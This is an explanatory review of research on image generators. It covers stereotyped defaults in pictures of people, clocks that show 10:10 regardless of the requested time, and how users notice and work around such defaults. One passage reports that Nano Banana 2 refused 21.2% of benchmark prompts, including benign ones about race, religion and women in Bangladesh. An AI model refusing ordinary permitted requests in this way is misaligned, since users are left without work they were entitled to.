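The best-known early example comes from a commentary that Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens published in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. They wanted to reverse the familiar charity-campaign image of a white doctor saving a Black child. According to Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, they asked Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors or traditional healers caring for sick white children.

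Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that the children were almost always Black, and that Alenichev estimates the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images. Of 152 images of traditional African healers helping white children, 25 showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes. Only one image in the whole experiment showed a Black figure tending to a white child. The team also generated 150 images of HIV patients, and in 148 of them the patient was Black. The prompt quoted for these, "HIV patient receiving care", doesn't mention race, so the result looks more like a default than an overruled request.

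Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when the prompt asked for both. Ethox describes one result in which the races were exactly swapped, with a white doctor helping Black children. A stereotype could explain this, but so could a more general weakness, since image models sometimes attach an adjective to the wrong noun. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require asking for white doctors with Black children and checking whether the races swapped as often. Neither account includes such a comparison, and Alenichev says he wasn't designing a rigorous study.

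Bianchi and colleagues had found similar cases in 2022. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", most of the people still had dark skin, though some now had blue eyes. A request for an African man's "mansion" still produced a simple hut. When they asked DALL-E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed her listening to somebody else. Replacing "disabled" with "blonde" fixed the problem, which shows that DALL-E could draw a woman leading a meeting. The researchers selected these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how often such requests fail.

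A few people repeated the Midjourney experiment on other systems. For *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, AlgorithmWatch asked Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and the Russian model Kandinsky for a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo hospital. None of them drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child in 16 pictures. The prompt didn't specify the child's skin colour, but AlgorithmWatch reports the same result with several other prompts. Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* describes similar trouble with a free version of Stable Diffusion. However, a user in a forum thread about the experiment, *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, got the requested picture from DALL-E on the first try. One success shows that a system can draw the scene, but not how reliably. All these tests used early systems.

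Sometimes a model can produce the requested picture, but not from a text prompt alone. Michigan Public reports that when the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway," it produced ragged, poor-looking people. He then added about 40 photographs to guide it, some of them retouched, and got the well-dressed older Africans he wanted.

### One scene, three prompts

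IMPLICIT-Bench, released in September 2026, centers on the comparison missing from the Midjourney experiment. For each scene, it tests whether a model follows a request that agrees with a stereotype as reliably as one that contradicts it.

The scenes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotypes that researchers use to test language models. Each entry is a pair of sentences, one with the stereotype and one with its opposite. Many of these sentences make poor image prompts. In one pair, only the first names Jerome and Tom indicate the race of somebody who is "very fast and athletic". Dai and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini extract the subject and the two contrasting attributes from each pair, such as "mover", "man" and "woman". The same model then wrote three prompts:

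- The neutral prompt is "A mover helping with relocation."
- The stereotype prompt is "A man mover helping with relocation."
- The anti-stereotype prompt is "A woman mover helping with relocation."

This produced 4,705 candidate scenes. Many of them showed no stereotype in practice, so the next step was to find those that did. Qwen-Image drew every prompt with three seeds, and two model judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, scored each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. If $s_n$, $s_s$ and $s_a$ are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype images from one seed, the neutral image's lean is

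$$\Delta x = |s_n - s_a| - |s_n - s_s|$$

Suppose the neutral image of the mover scores 4, the stereotype image 5 and the anti-stereotype image 1. The neutral image is 3 points from the anti-stereotype image and 1 point from the stereotype image, so the lean is $3 - 1 = 2$. A positive lean means that the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept a scene if its average lean over the three seeds was positive according to either judge, which left 1,831 scenes. Requiring both judges to agree would have left 978.

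Some scenes picked this way will have leaned toward the stereotype only by chance. To check, they redrew 300 kept and 300 rejected scenes with new seeds. By Qwen3-VL's scores, 61.2% of the kept scenes still leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. Most of the selected defaults are therefore real, but many are weak.

The formula also has a less obvious effect. If a model ignores the request completely and draws the same man for all three prompts, the three scores are equal and the lean is 0, so the scene doesn't qualify. The selection therefore tends to leave out some of the worst failures. (The mover stayed in even though Qwen-Image never drew the woman, presumably because a judge scored some of the men differently.)

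Twelve student volunteers from the research group checked a random 100 of the selected scenes. They said the association was a real stereotype in 75.9% of their judgments and said it was not in 7.3%. They also rated the images from 0 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The stereotype images averaged 3.78, the neutral ones 3.17 and the anti-stereotype ones 1.60, so the neutral images looked much more like the stereotype than like its opposite.

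The volunteers' average ratings correlated with the two judges' scores at 0.76 and 0.78. But the judges made some odd mistakes. For a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, both gave a 4 for a stereotype about men, while the volunteers gave an average of 0.42. For the main results, Dai and colleagues used a simpler question, which was whether the image shows one of the two attributes, the other, or neither.

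### How often the request wins

On neutral prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. It followed 72.0% of requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of requests for its opposite. When it failed to draw the opposite, the image more often showed neither attribute (35.2% of all images for these requests) than the stereotype (16.7%).

The results depend heavily on the strength of the default, which Dai and colleagues measured by how many of a scene's three neutral images showed the stereotype:

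| Neutral images with the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests followed | Anti-stereotype requests followed | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Where the default is strongest, the model follows 97% of the requests that agree with the default and only 54% of those that contradict it. The 97% is weak evidence of prompt following, because a model that already draws a man for "a mover" will also draw one for "a man mover", even if it ignores the word "man".

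In the table, anti-stereotype requests succeed more often where the default is strong (53.5%) than where there is none (38.9%), but they fail in different ways. Without a default, 58% of the anti-stereotype images show neither attribute, in many cases probably because the attribute is hard to draw or to see. Leaving out all images that show neither attribute gives a better measure of how strongly the default works against the request. Qwen-Image followed the request in 93% of the remaining images where there was no default, 81% where the default was weaker and 63% where it was strongest.

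Asking for the opposite still helps a great deal. In the group with the strongest stereotypes, every image from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, compared with 31% when the prompt asked for the opposite.

The 54% is an average over hundreds of scenes. Every request might work about half the time, or half might always work and the rest never, so a user can't conclude from the average that two tries will probably be enough. Trying again with a new seed would be a poor strategy for "a woman mover".

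Dai and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had not been used to choose the scenes. It followed 61.6% of the stereotype requests and 33.0% of the anti-stereotype requests. In the scenes where its own default was strongest, it followed 96.4% and 37.8%, respectively. In those scenes, 47.6% of the images made from anti-stereotype requests showed the stereotype, so these requests produced the stereotype more often than what the user had asked for.

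Qwen-Image, the newer model, did better than Stable Diffusion 3, but the comparison may be biased in its favor. The selection tended to remove scenes in which Qwen-Image ignored the request completely, but had no similar effect for Stable Diffusion 3.

### How much the numbers can support

The 52% default rate applies only to scenes chosen because Qwen-Image had a default in them. About a third of all 4,705 candidates leaned toward the stereotype, but the candidates came from lists of known stereotypes, so the rate for ordinary prompts is unknown. The selection matters less for the comparison between groups. On new seeds, the gap between the two kinds of request was 45.7 points in scenes where the default had been strongest and close to zero in scenes where there had been none.

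The choice of judge affects the measured rates more than the pattern. GPT-5.4 labeled images "neither" much more often than Qwen3-VL did. By GPT-5.4's labels, the default rate was 37.0%, 3.5% of neutral images showed the opposite of the stereotype, and the image model followed 54.1% of the stereotype requests and 40.5% of the anti-stereotype ones. The two judges agreed on 77% of images and assigned opposite attributes to only 0.8%. The strongest group still had a gap of 97.0% to 59.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

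Attributes that hardly show in a picture also affect the results. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, both explicit prompts succeeded on the same seed at most 12% of the time. Dai and colleagues set aside these 151 scenes as diagnostic cases, and removing them barely changes the main result (97.3% against 54.2% in the strongest group). The same problem occurs outside those four categories. One scene about professions contrasts a "smart" chess player with a "dumb" one, and it is hard to say what either should look like.

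The neutral prompts aren't always neutral, either. In a check of 300 candidate scenes, GPT-5.6 found a cue for one side in 63% of the neutral prompts. One of them, "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait", is meant to leave open whether the people are rich or poor, but "simple" may suggest poverty. The anti-stereotype prompt keeps that word and adds "wealthy", so the model gets conflicting instructions. Some of the failures may therefore come from other words in the prompt.

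Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that strong defaults cause requests to fail. If the training data contains few pictures of women movers, a model could both draw men by default and be bad at drawing women movers when asked. Weakening the default on neutral prompts might then not help users who ask for a woman. A causal test would have to change the default and measure whether the model followed requests better. The study tries to weaken defaults, but it measures the effect only on neutral prompts.

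### Can a model follow requests well and still have strong defaults?

*BiasIG* scores the two separately. Its 47,040 prompts include some that name only an occupation, a trait or a relationship, and others that add a sex, race or age. The implicit score compares the people drawn for the first kind with population or workforce statistics. The explicit score is the share of images that show the requested attribute:

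$$S_{\text{exp}} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

*BiasIG* compares eight models and finds that failures to follow explicit requests are less common in the more advanced ones, though these date from 2024 at the latest. The models followed requests for a particular sex well and requests for a particular age less well. PixArt-Σ had the best explicit results of the eight but the lowest implicit score, 82.35, compared with 89.32 for Stable Diffusion XL. A model can therefore follow explicit requests well and still have unusually skewed defaults.

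Unlike IMPLICIT-Bench, *BiasIG* doesn't separate requests that agree with a stereotype from those that contradict it. Suppose a model always draws a female nurse when asked for one, but draws a male nurse only half the times it is asked. If the benchmark requests each equally often, the model scores 75%, the same as a model that gets three quarters of both right. A model's explicit score could therefore improve mostly because it got better at the easier requests, which agree with the stereotype.

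All eight models struggled with prompts about relationships, which require several people with different attributes. These prompts also said which person should stand on the left, to make clear who was who. In the examples shown, models failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife but managed a white husband with an East Asian wife. The Midjourney experiment lacked this kind of reverse comparison, which would have helped. If the models were mixing up the adjectives at random, both couples should fail about equally often, so the difference suggests a learned association. However, the evidence is a set of sample images, without a count of how often each couple failed.

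### Does an unrelated setting weaken the stereotype?

A user might also try to avoid a stereotype by placing a person in a setting unrelated to their job. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextBias* with 92 occupations. They prompted for each person with no setting, in a setting related to the job, and in an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image generated 66,240 images, and GPT-5-mini labelled 30 features of each, including gender, clothing and objects.

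Gender hardly changed with the setting. Dancers were women in at least 98% of each model's images, nurses were women in 99%, and carpenters were men in at least 97%. This is good evidence that the default is stable, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the prompts. None of these prompts asked for a man, and a nurse is no less likely to be a woman in a park than in a hospital.

Clothing and tools are a better test, because people don't usually take them everywhere. Kolli and colleagues report coats on doctors in 31% to 50% of images, depending on the model, and aprons on bakers in 31% to 33%. The aprons appeared almost equally often in all three kinds of setting, but the coats did so in only two of the four models. The percentages for coats, aprons and welders' gloves oddly cluster around a third, which suggests that they may be shares of all the items listed rather than shares of images.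 An apron in an unrelated setting could also be a sensible choice, since without it nobody could tell that the person was a baker.

Kolli and colleagues also measured how concentrated each feature was on a few values, using the same entropy formula as *OpenBias*. When they pooled all the occupations, the average rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they calculated it for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694, so the pooled increase doesn't necessarily mean that unusual settings made stereotypes stronger.

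Clothing can become more uniform across jobs while becoming less uniform within each one. For example, nurses in scrubs and chefs in white jackets may mostly appear in T-shirts when the prompt places them at the beach. An unrelated setting therefore makes people with different jobs look more alike without making the pictures of each job more stereotyped. It has very little effect on the gender of the people shown.

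### What about the newest models?

Dai and colleagues tested two recent commercial models, but only on the neutral prompts:

| Model | Stereotype score (0–5) | Images that matched the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2's stereotype score may be high partly because the model draws well. A model that fails to draw a recognisable mover can't draw a stereotypical one, so Stable Diffusion 3's failures may make it look less biased than it is. Drawing skill can't explain Nano Banana 2's lower score, because Nano Banana 2 matched the prompt almost as often as GPT Image 2.

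Nano Banana 2's score covers an easier, or at least different, set of scenes because the model returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. It refused the prompt "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" on every attempt. A refusal also leaves the user without a picture that departs from the default.

GPT Image 2's 99.6% match on neutral prompts doesn't show whether it would draw a woman mover when asked, because neutral prompts don't contradict the default. It might, since Qwen-Image matched more neutral prompts than Stable Diffusion 3 and also followed more anti-stereotype requests, but that compares only two models. Running the other two prompts of each scene on GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 would answer the question for those models, except for any requests they refused.

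## Why do generated clocks show 10:10 when another time is requested?

IMPLICIT-Bench left open whether a strong default causes a model to fail when the prompt asks for something else. Clocks are a cleaner way to study this than pictures of people. A mover's sex can be hard to tell from a drawing, and people disagree about what counts as a stereotype. A watch showing 10:10 isn't demeaning to anyone, and the positions of its two hands show whether the picture matches the requested time.

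### Where ten past ten comes from

Watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*, note that advertisements from the 1920s and 1930s almost always showed 8:20. Both settings are symmetrical and leave the logo uncovered, but 10:10 looks more like a smile. In their experiment, 46 people rated photographs of 20 watches, each shown at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30. The participants found the watches more pleasant at 10:10 than at the other two times, and none of them noticed that the photographs used the same three times throughout.

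The usual explanation is that models learned 10:10 from these photographs. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* gives this explanation, with the caveat that a lot of it is guessing. Researchers could test it by counting the times shown on clocks in a searchable training set, much as Seshadri and colleagues counted engineers in LAION. Even if 10:10 proved as common as expected, that would explain why a model draws it when the prompt gives no time, but not why a model draws it when the prompt asks for "2:35".

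### Fifty-two models, three clocks per image

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image models through Magnific, a commercial platform that gives access to many companies' models. Each prompt asked for three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. When the prompt gave times, they were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in varying order. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and the request about the time took one of four forms:

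- no time;
- the three times in digits;
- the position of each hand in words, such as "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3";
- the same words plus an attached drawing of three plain dials with the hands in the correct positions.

All 52 models drew clocks with no time requested. Only the 20 current models (each company's latest generation and its variants) were tested in the other conditions.

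Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then reported where each hand pointed in every image. They were not told which model had made the image or what time the prompt had requested. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. When the two readings disagreed, a Google model cast a third vote, and Cazzaniga decided the few clocks still unsettled.

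When the prompt didn't request a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images from the 52 models. The table shows the results for the 20 current models, and for the 12 of them that Cazzaniga tested again on a second platform, Higgsfield.

| Request | All three at 10:10 (20 models) | All three correct (20 models) | All three correct (12 models, Higgsfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 69% | – | – |
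| Digits | 21% | 34% | 54% |
| Hands described in words | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| Words and drawing | 2% | 75% | 81% |

Writing the time clearly in the prompt helps, but two thirds of the images still had at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands did no better than using digits (−4 points, 95% interval −10 to +1). Adding the drawing improved results by 37 points over digits on the 18 models that accept one (interval 28 to 45).

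The results on Higgsfield are higher because it lacks several of the weakest models. The same 12 models scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific, so the findings don't depend on one platform, though they could differ for other models.

The 34% also depends on the task being to draw three clocks at once. When each clock was counted separately, 43% were correct with digits. Asking for three "identical" clocks may also have made three different times less likely, although the prompt specified that only the design should be identical.

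The AI models used to read the clocks are another possible source of error. Popular Science cites a 2025 test in which people read 89.1% of analogue clocks correctly and the best AI model only 39.4%. Cazzaniga's AI readers are newer, were allowed a generous margin of error, and agreed on 96% of the clocks. But they could make the same mistakes, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the agreed readings by hand.

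#### What the drawing changes

Some models also copied the drawing's look, which made the dials flatter and plainer. A plain dial may be easier to draw or to read correctly, so part of the 37 points could come from the simpler dial. Cazzaniga suggests attaching the same drawing without hands as a control. If the clocks improved just as much, the drawn angles would not be the reason.

This hardly matters to a user who only needs a clock at 2:35, because the drawing works either way. The user does need to have a picture of the desired result, though. A short script can draw a dial, but many other requests would need something closer to the photographs that Malik Afegbua gave Midjourney.

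### Strong defaults and failed requests

The 34% average describes hardly any of the models. With digits, eight of the 20 got 59 of their 72 images right, and the other twelve got 2 of 108. Their defaults don't explain the split:

| Model (on Magnific) | Clocks at 10:10, no time requested | Images correct, digits | Images correct, words and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
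| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 of 27 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws 10:10 if the prompt gives no time, but it correctly drew all the times requested in digits. Ideogram 4.5 never got all three clocks right from digits, even though it rarely draws 10:10 by default. Nine images is a small sample, but the Higgsfield results show the same difference, with 18 of 18 for Seedream 5 Pro and 0 of 18 for Ideogram 4.5.

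A strong default therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model will override a request. Across the 20 current models, the correlation between how often a model draws clocks at 10:10 by default and how often its images are correct when the requested time is written in digits is −0.24. Without the two GPT models it is +0.19, so there is no consistent relationship. However, the models differ in many other ways, and a default could still make it harder for a single model to follow requests.

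Some models seem to default to 10:10 regardless of the time requested. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave it in digits or described the hands. When the time was in digits, these three models produced 81 of the 136 clocks that stayed at 10:10. But more than half of the 309 wrong clocks from all 20 models showed something other than 10:10, including 26 with the hour and minute hands swapped, so removing the default would not have corrected those clocks.

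The two GPT models, both versions of OpenAI's gpt-image-2.5, got every image right on both platforms in all three conditions with a requested time. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes their release on 8 September. OpenAI has since released newer versions, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026).

### Can a model read the time but not draw it?

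Before the main study, Cazzaniga ran a pilot on all 52 models with the requested times written in digits. In six images, the requested time appeared as text on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10. Seedream 4 4K, for example, printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the date windows of three watches whose hands all showed 10:10.

In those six images, at least, the request had reached the image model. Cazzaniga concludes that the model understood the time as a string but didn't turn it into hand positions. This may overstate the model's understanding, since copying "2:35" into a small window requires no knowledge of clocks.

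Several models can put the hands in the right place when given the drawing. MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct images to nine out of nine. Such models seem to have trouble turning words into hand positions. Prompts that described the positions didn't help, so the problem isn't just working out where the hands go at 2:35. Krea 2 failed even with the drawing, so it may have a different problem, or it may make little use of attached images.

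### Replacing the written time with angles

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, avoid the written time. They first tested four older open models on 48 times at quarter-hour intervals, with 960 images per model. A clock counted as correct only if both hands were within 6° of the target. For the minute hand, this is a tolerance of one minute, compared with five in Cazzaniga's study.

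Fewer than 1% of the clocks showed a time close enough to the requested one to pass. A clock stopped at a random minute would pass about 0.4% of the time, since three of the 720 possible minutes are close enough. The hands were off by about 90° on average, as they would be if they pointed in random directions. The requested time therefore had almost no effect on where the hands pointed. In a separate count, 10:10 was the most common result for several models, even though the requested times varied. Its share of readable clocks ranged from 26% for Flux.1 to 48% for Flux.2.

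Their method adds angles to Stable Diffusion 2.1 as follows:

1. It converts the time, $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, into an angle for each hand, measured clockwise from 12:

$$\theta_h = 360^\circ \cdot \frac{h + m/60}{12}, \qquad \theta_m = 360^\circ \cdot \frac{m}{60}$$

 For 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand at 210°.

2. It replaces each angle with the pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. As plain numbers, 359° and 1° are far apart, although they point in almost the same direction. Their pairs are nearly identical.

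3. A small network turns the two pairs into two special tokens, one for each hand. These are embeddings that take the place of ordinary words in the prompt, in the phrase "a … hour hand and a … minute hand". The text encoder then processes the prompt as usual.

4. During training, the method often restricts each token's influence to a box around its own hand, or around the whole clock. In 15% of the examples there is no restriction, so that the finished model can work without boxes.

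5. A second round of training teaches the model to prefer the correct assignment of angles over one with the hands swapped.

With these tokens, 63% to 78% of the clocks were correct, depending on which of three automatic readers was used. People judged 75% correct in a smaller sample. Stable Diffusion 2.1 stayed below 1% when the prompt described the hands in ordinary words, and also when the model was fine-tuned with written times.

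The failure of ordinary fine-tuning is also relevant to the advertising explanation, because the 10,406 training clocks covered nearly every minute of the dial and showed 10:10 less often than average. Training on them didn't teach this model what "7:15" looks like. Balanced pictures may well weaken a default, but Güzelant and colleagues don't report whether they did in this test.

Numeric input alone wasn't enough either. When the network received plain angles instead of sine and cosine pairs, accuracy stayed below 1%. Without the boxes in training, accuracy was about 10%. The result also varied across three training runs, averaging 72% with a standard deviation of 11 points, largely because the network swapped the hands more often in some runs.

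The same method works for fractions of round objects, such as a quarter of a pizza. The original models came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. With the tokens, they did so 89.5% of the time, and almost as often for objects that weren't in the training data.

The method needs training pictures with exact measurements, and it only covers quantities that can be expressed as angles. Güzelant and colleagues argue that language is an unreliable way to specify precise geometry. That fits the older models they tested, but the GPT 2.5 models drew all of Cazzaniga's times from text alone, so a written prompt can evidently specify a time to within five minutes if the model handles it well.

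### The full wine glass and other familiar pictures

The wine glass has had no comparable test, and the evidence for current models is mostly anecdotal. The original complaint concerned DALL-E. A later reply in *Why Can't ChatGPT* calls the problem resolved with OpenAI's next image model, and a comment from Liverpool Hope University also says GPT-4o drew a full glass. The comment takes this as a sign that the model understands "fullness", but this is weak evidence because the model could also have learned from more pictures of full glasses. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* describes an attempt to train an older model to draw them.

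A fix for wine may not carry over to other drinks. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) lists "The cup is filled to the brim with hot coffee" as a failure case for commercial models. It recommends training on better pictures and captions of objects in such states.

Image models have similar trouble with things that have one famous appearance. In *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 drew a round planet for "Octagon-shaped Earth" and an ordinary painting for "Knitted Mona Lisa". The same model was able to draw the requested versions, and did so when the text was used to guide it in a different way.

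Commercial models usually obey simple requests to leave something out. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, they drew the unwanted object in at most 12% of images, compared with 34% to 64% for open models. The commercial models did much worse with objects that should be hidden from view. Nano Banana showed them in 95% of images, though that figure is probably inflated because the researchers kept only prompts on which Gemini had already failed at least once.

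*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* covers a wider range of unusual requests, with 1,092 scenarios that change a law of nature or society and state what the picture should show. Nano Banana Pro did best of the 14 models on these, but its score fell from 0.93 on the ordinary versions to 0.76 with one judge, and from 0.95 to 0.67 with the other. Qwen-Image's scores from the same judges fell from 0.80 to 0.38 and from 0.83 to 0.35. The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a model that fails the ordinary version of a scene gets zero for the unusual one.

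Nano Banana Pro handled altered laws of physics relatively well but was among the worst models at drawing clocks. When prompts gave the time in digits, it produced no correct images on Magnific and three out of 18 on Higgsfield.

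## Do users notice, and what does it cost them?

A user who asks for a clock at 2:35 and gets one at 10:10 can easily see the mistake. A model's default way of depicting people is harder to notice, because users can't detect it from a single picture and may share the assumption behind it. Such defaults can create extra work for users, misrepresent the people shown, and change what other viewers believe.

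### How people judge pictures of their own group

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, compared people's expectations with the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person" and versions that added a gender, a country or both. In 133 online sessions, crowd workers looked at the 50 images for "person", chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond, with the image closest to their expectations alone at the top and the furthest alone at the bottom.

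The researchers also measured how typical each image was, meaning its average similarity to the other 49. People placed the third most typical image at the bottom in 39 of the 133 sessions, compared with about three expected by chance. The image people most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality. So the pictures most characteristic of the model were not the ones people expected.

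Everyone had to rank one image last, even if they would have been happy with all 20, so a last-place ranking doesn't necessarily mean that someone disliked the image. People also disagreed about what "a person" should look like, since even the favourite image was ranked first in only 14 sessions.

In the 14 interviews, each participant saw images for two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality. A woman from Bangladesh looked at the results for "person" from her country and said, "I'm literally not seeing any women here." She found the images for "woman from Bangladesh" fairly accurate, but none of the 50 showed anybody who looked like people from her Indigenous community. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets. A man from an Indian city accepted that mostly rural pictures made sense for a mostly rural country, but had still hoped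 for one or two images of somebody like him.

Some participants were angry. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which replaces images it classes as unsafe with black squares, had blacked out eight of the 50 images for "woman from Venezuela". The Venezuelan participant was too upset to talk for the first few minutes of her ranking task, and she found some of the remaining images sexualised too. A nonbinary participant described the people in the images for "person of nonbinary gender" as "women-lite". Ghosh and colleagues checked this by comparing those images with the ones for "woman" and "man", and found similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.78 for "woman" and 0.38 to 0.46 for "man".

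Another of the researchers' checks is less convincing. The Venezuelan participant said the women all looked alike, and the researchers took similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 within that set as confirmation. But the images for "person" scored 0.67 to 0.83, so the Venezuelan women were not unusually uniform by this measure.

A default is also far easier to notice in 50 images shown at once than in the one or four that an ordinary user gets.

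Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the model is old. But judges from eight countries had similar complaints about Gemini's pictures of their own cultures, so the problem isn't limited to one model. There is fairly good evidence that people find themselves misrepresented, but only weak evidence of how often it happens with current models.

Most of the evidence about disabled people concerns what the models draw, not how a range of disabled users respond. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports that the failed request to DALL-E for a disabled woman leading a meeting came from a team that included Ria Kalluri, who identifies as disabled, but this is a single example from a researcher. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Mack and colleagues (2024), who found that image generators depict disabled people as wheelchair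 users, although many don't use a wheelchair.

### The work of getting around a default

De Groote and Riccio (2026), in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, watched ten artists try to get past such defaults in Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist first chose a scene they expected the model to get wrong, then described the picture they wanted and the stereotype they feared. They could generate up to ten images and thought aloud as they worked. The website made a new picture for every prompt, so they couldn't refine an earlier one.

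| What the artist wanted | What the model drew | What the artist tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic Japanese girl in a kimono | An anime-style girl | "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" instead of "kimono" | A realistic girl, who looked Chinese or Vietnamese to the artist |
| A female AI researcher | A polished young white woman | "No white person", "No pretty face", "No glasses" | All three features still appeared |
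| A gay man | A muscular white man with little clothing | "Fully clothed", then a winter scene in the mountains | Clothed only in the mountains |
| A landscape in southern Italy | Scenery resembling Tuscany | A long description with wind farms and distant mountains | A suitable landscape |

Correcting one stereotype sometimes seemed to introduce another. When the artist who wanted a picture of an AI researcher added "Japanese" to her prompt, the setting changed from a bright office to an office where it was dark outside. She connected the darkness with a stereotype about overwork in Japan.

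Another artist asked for a tired café owner at the end of a long shift and varied only the woman's background. The blonde woman often smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and were shown working. De Groote and Riccio describe this as a shift from a glamorous stereotype to a working-class one. But the prompt asked for a tired woman, so the unsmiling pictures followed it better than the smiling ones. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since there were so few images per prompt.

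An artist who wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure decided before generating any images to avoid the word "prophet", because he feared a caricature. He described a man in the desert with a camel instead, and one result showed the camel's head in the man's hands. He thought the image might offend religious viewers because it resembled a sensitive moment in Islamic history.

The artist was pleasantly surprised that the model drew a woman for "cafe owner" without being told to, and that it accepted a request to draw two men kissing.

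The study is good evidence that users do extra work and sometimes still fail, but it doesn't show how much of that work stereotypes cause. The artists deliberately chose difficult scenes, and any difficult picture can take several tries. De Groote and Riccio didn't compare the number of attempts with the number needed for scenes that fit the model's defaults. A better test would give the same artists matched requests, such as one for a clothed gay couple and one for a clothed straight couple, and count the attempts each request took.

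### When the stereotype is what the user expected

Other users see nothing to correct. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the United States about pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. They first described or sketched what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person", then saw the generated images. The participants did not know until the end of the interview that AI had made the images.

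Many of the participants' mental pictures were themselves stereotypes. One participant imagined a scientist as a man in a white coat and huge glasses. Another associated a French person with narrow streets, a small café and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Participants talked mostly about backgrounds, poses, expressions and clothes. They rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity in their expectations unless the images made them very noticeable.

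One participant was inclined to expect dark skin and facial hair for the prompt "a Bangladeshi person", and said she would probably accept a picture with a beard and matching clothes. She was unsure what Bangladeshis looked like and was going by her Indian friends. The Bangladeshi woman Ghosh and colleagues interviewed saw images for nearly the same prompt and asked where the women were. The two saw pictures from different models, but the contrast shows that it matters who rates the pictures, because people who know a group only from pictures are more likely to find the usual picture convincing.

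Barve and colleagues conclude from interviews that users often saw stereotypical images as closer to their expectations, but participants' choices between images showed no clear preference. Each participant made nine choices between images from the original prompt and images from a version that a language model had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. Of the 153 choices, 72 (47%) favoured the rewritten version, 66 (43%) favoured the original and 15 (10%) were undecided. The six-choice gap could easily be due to chance.

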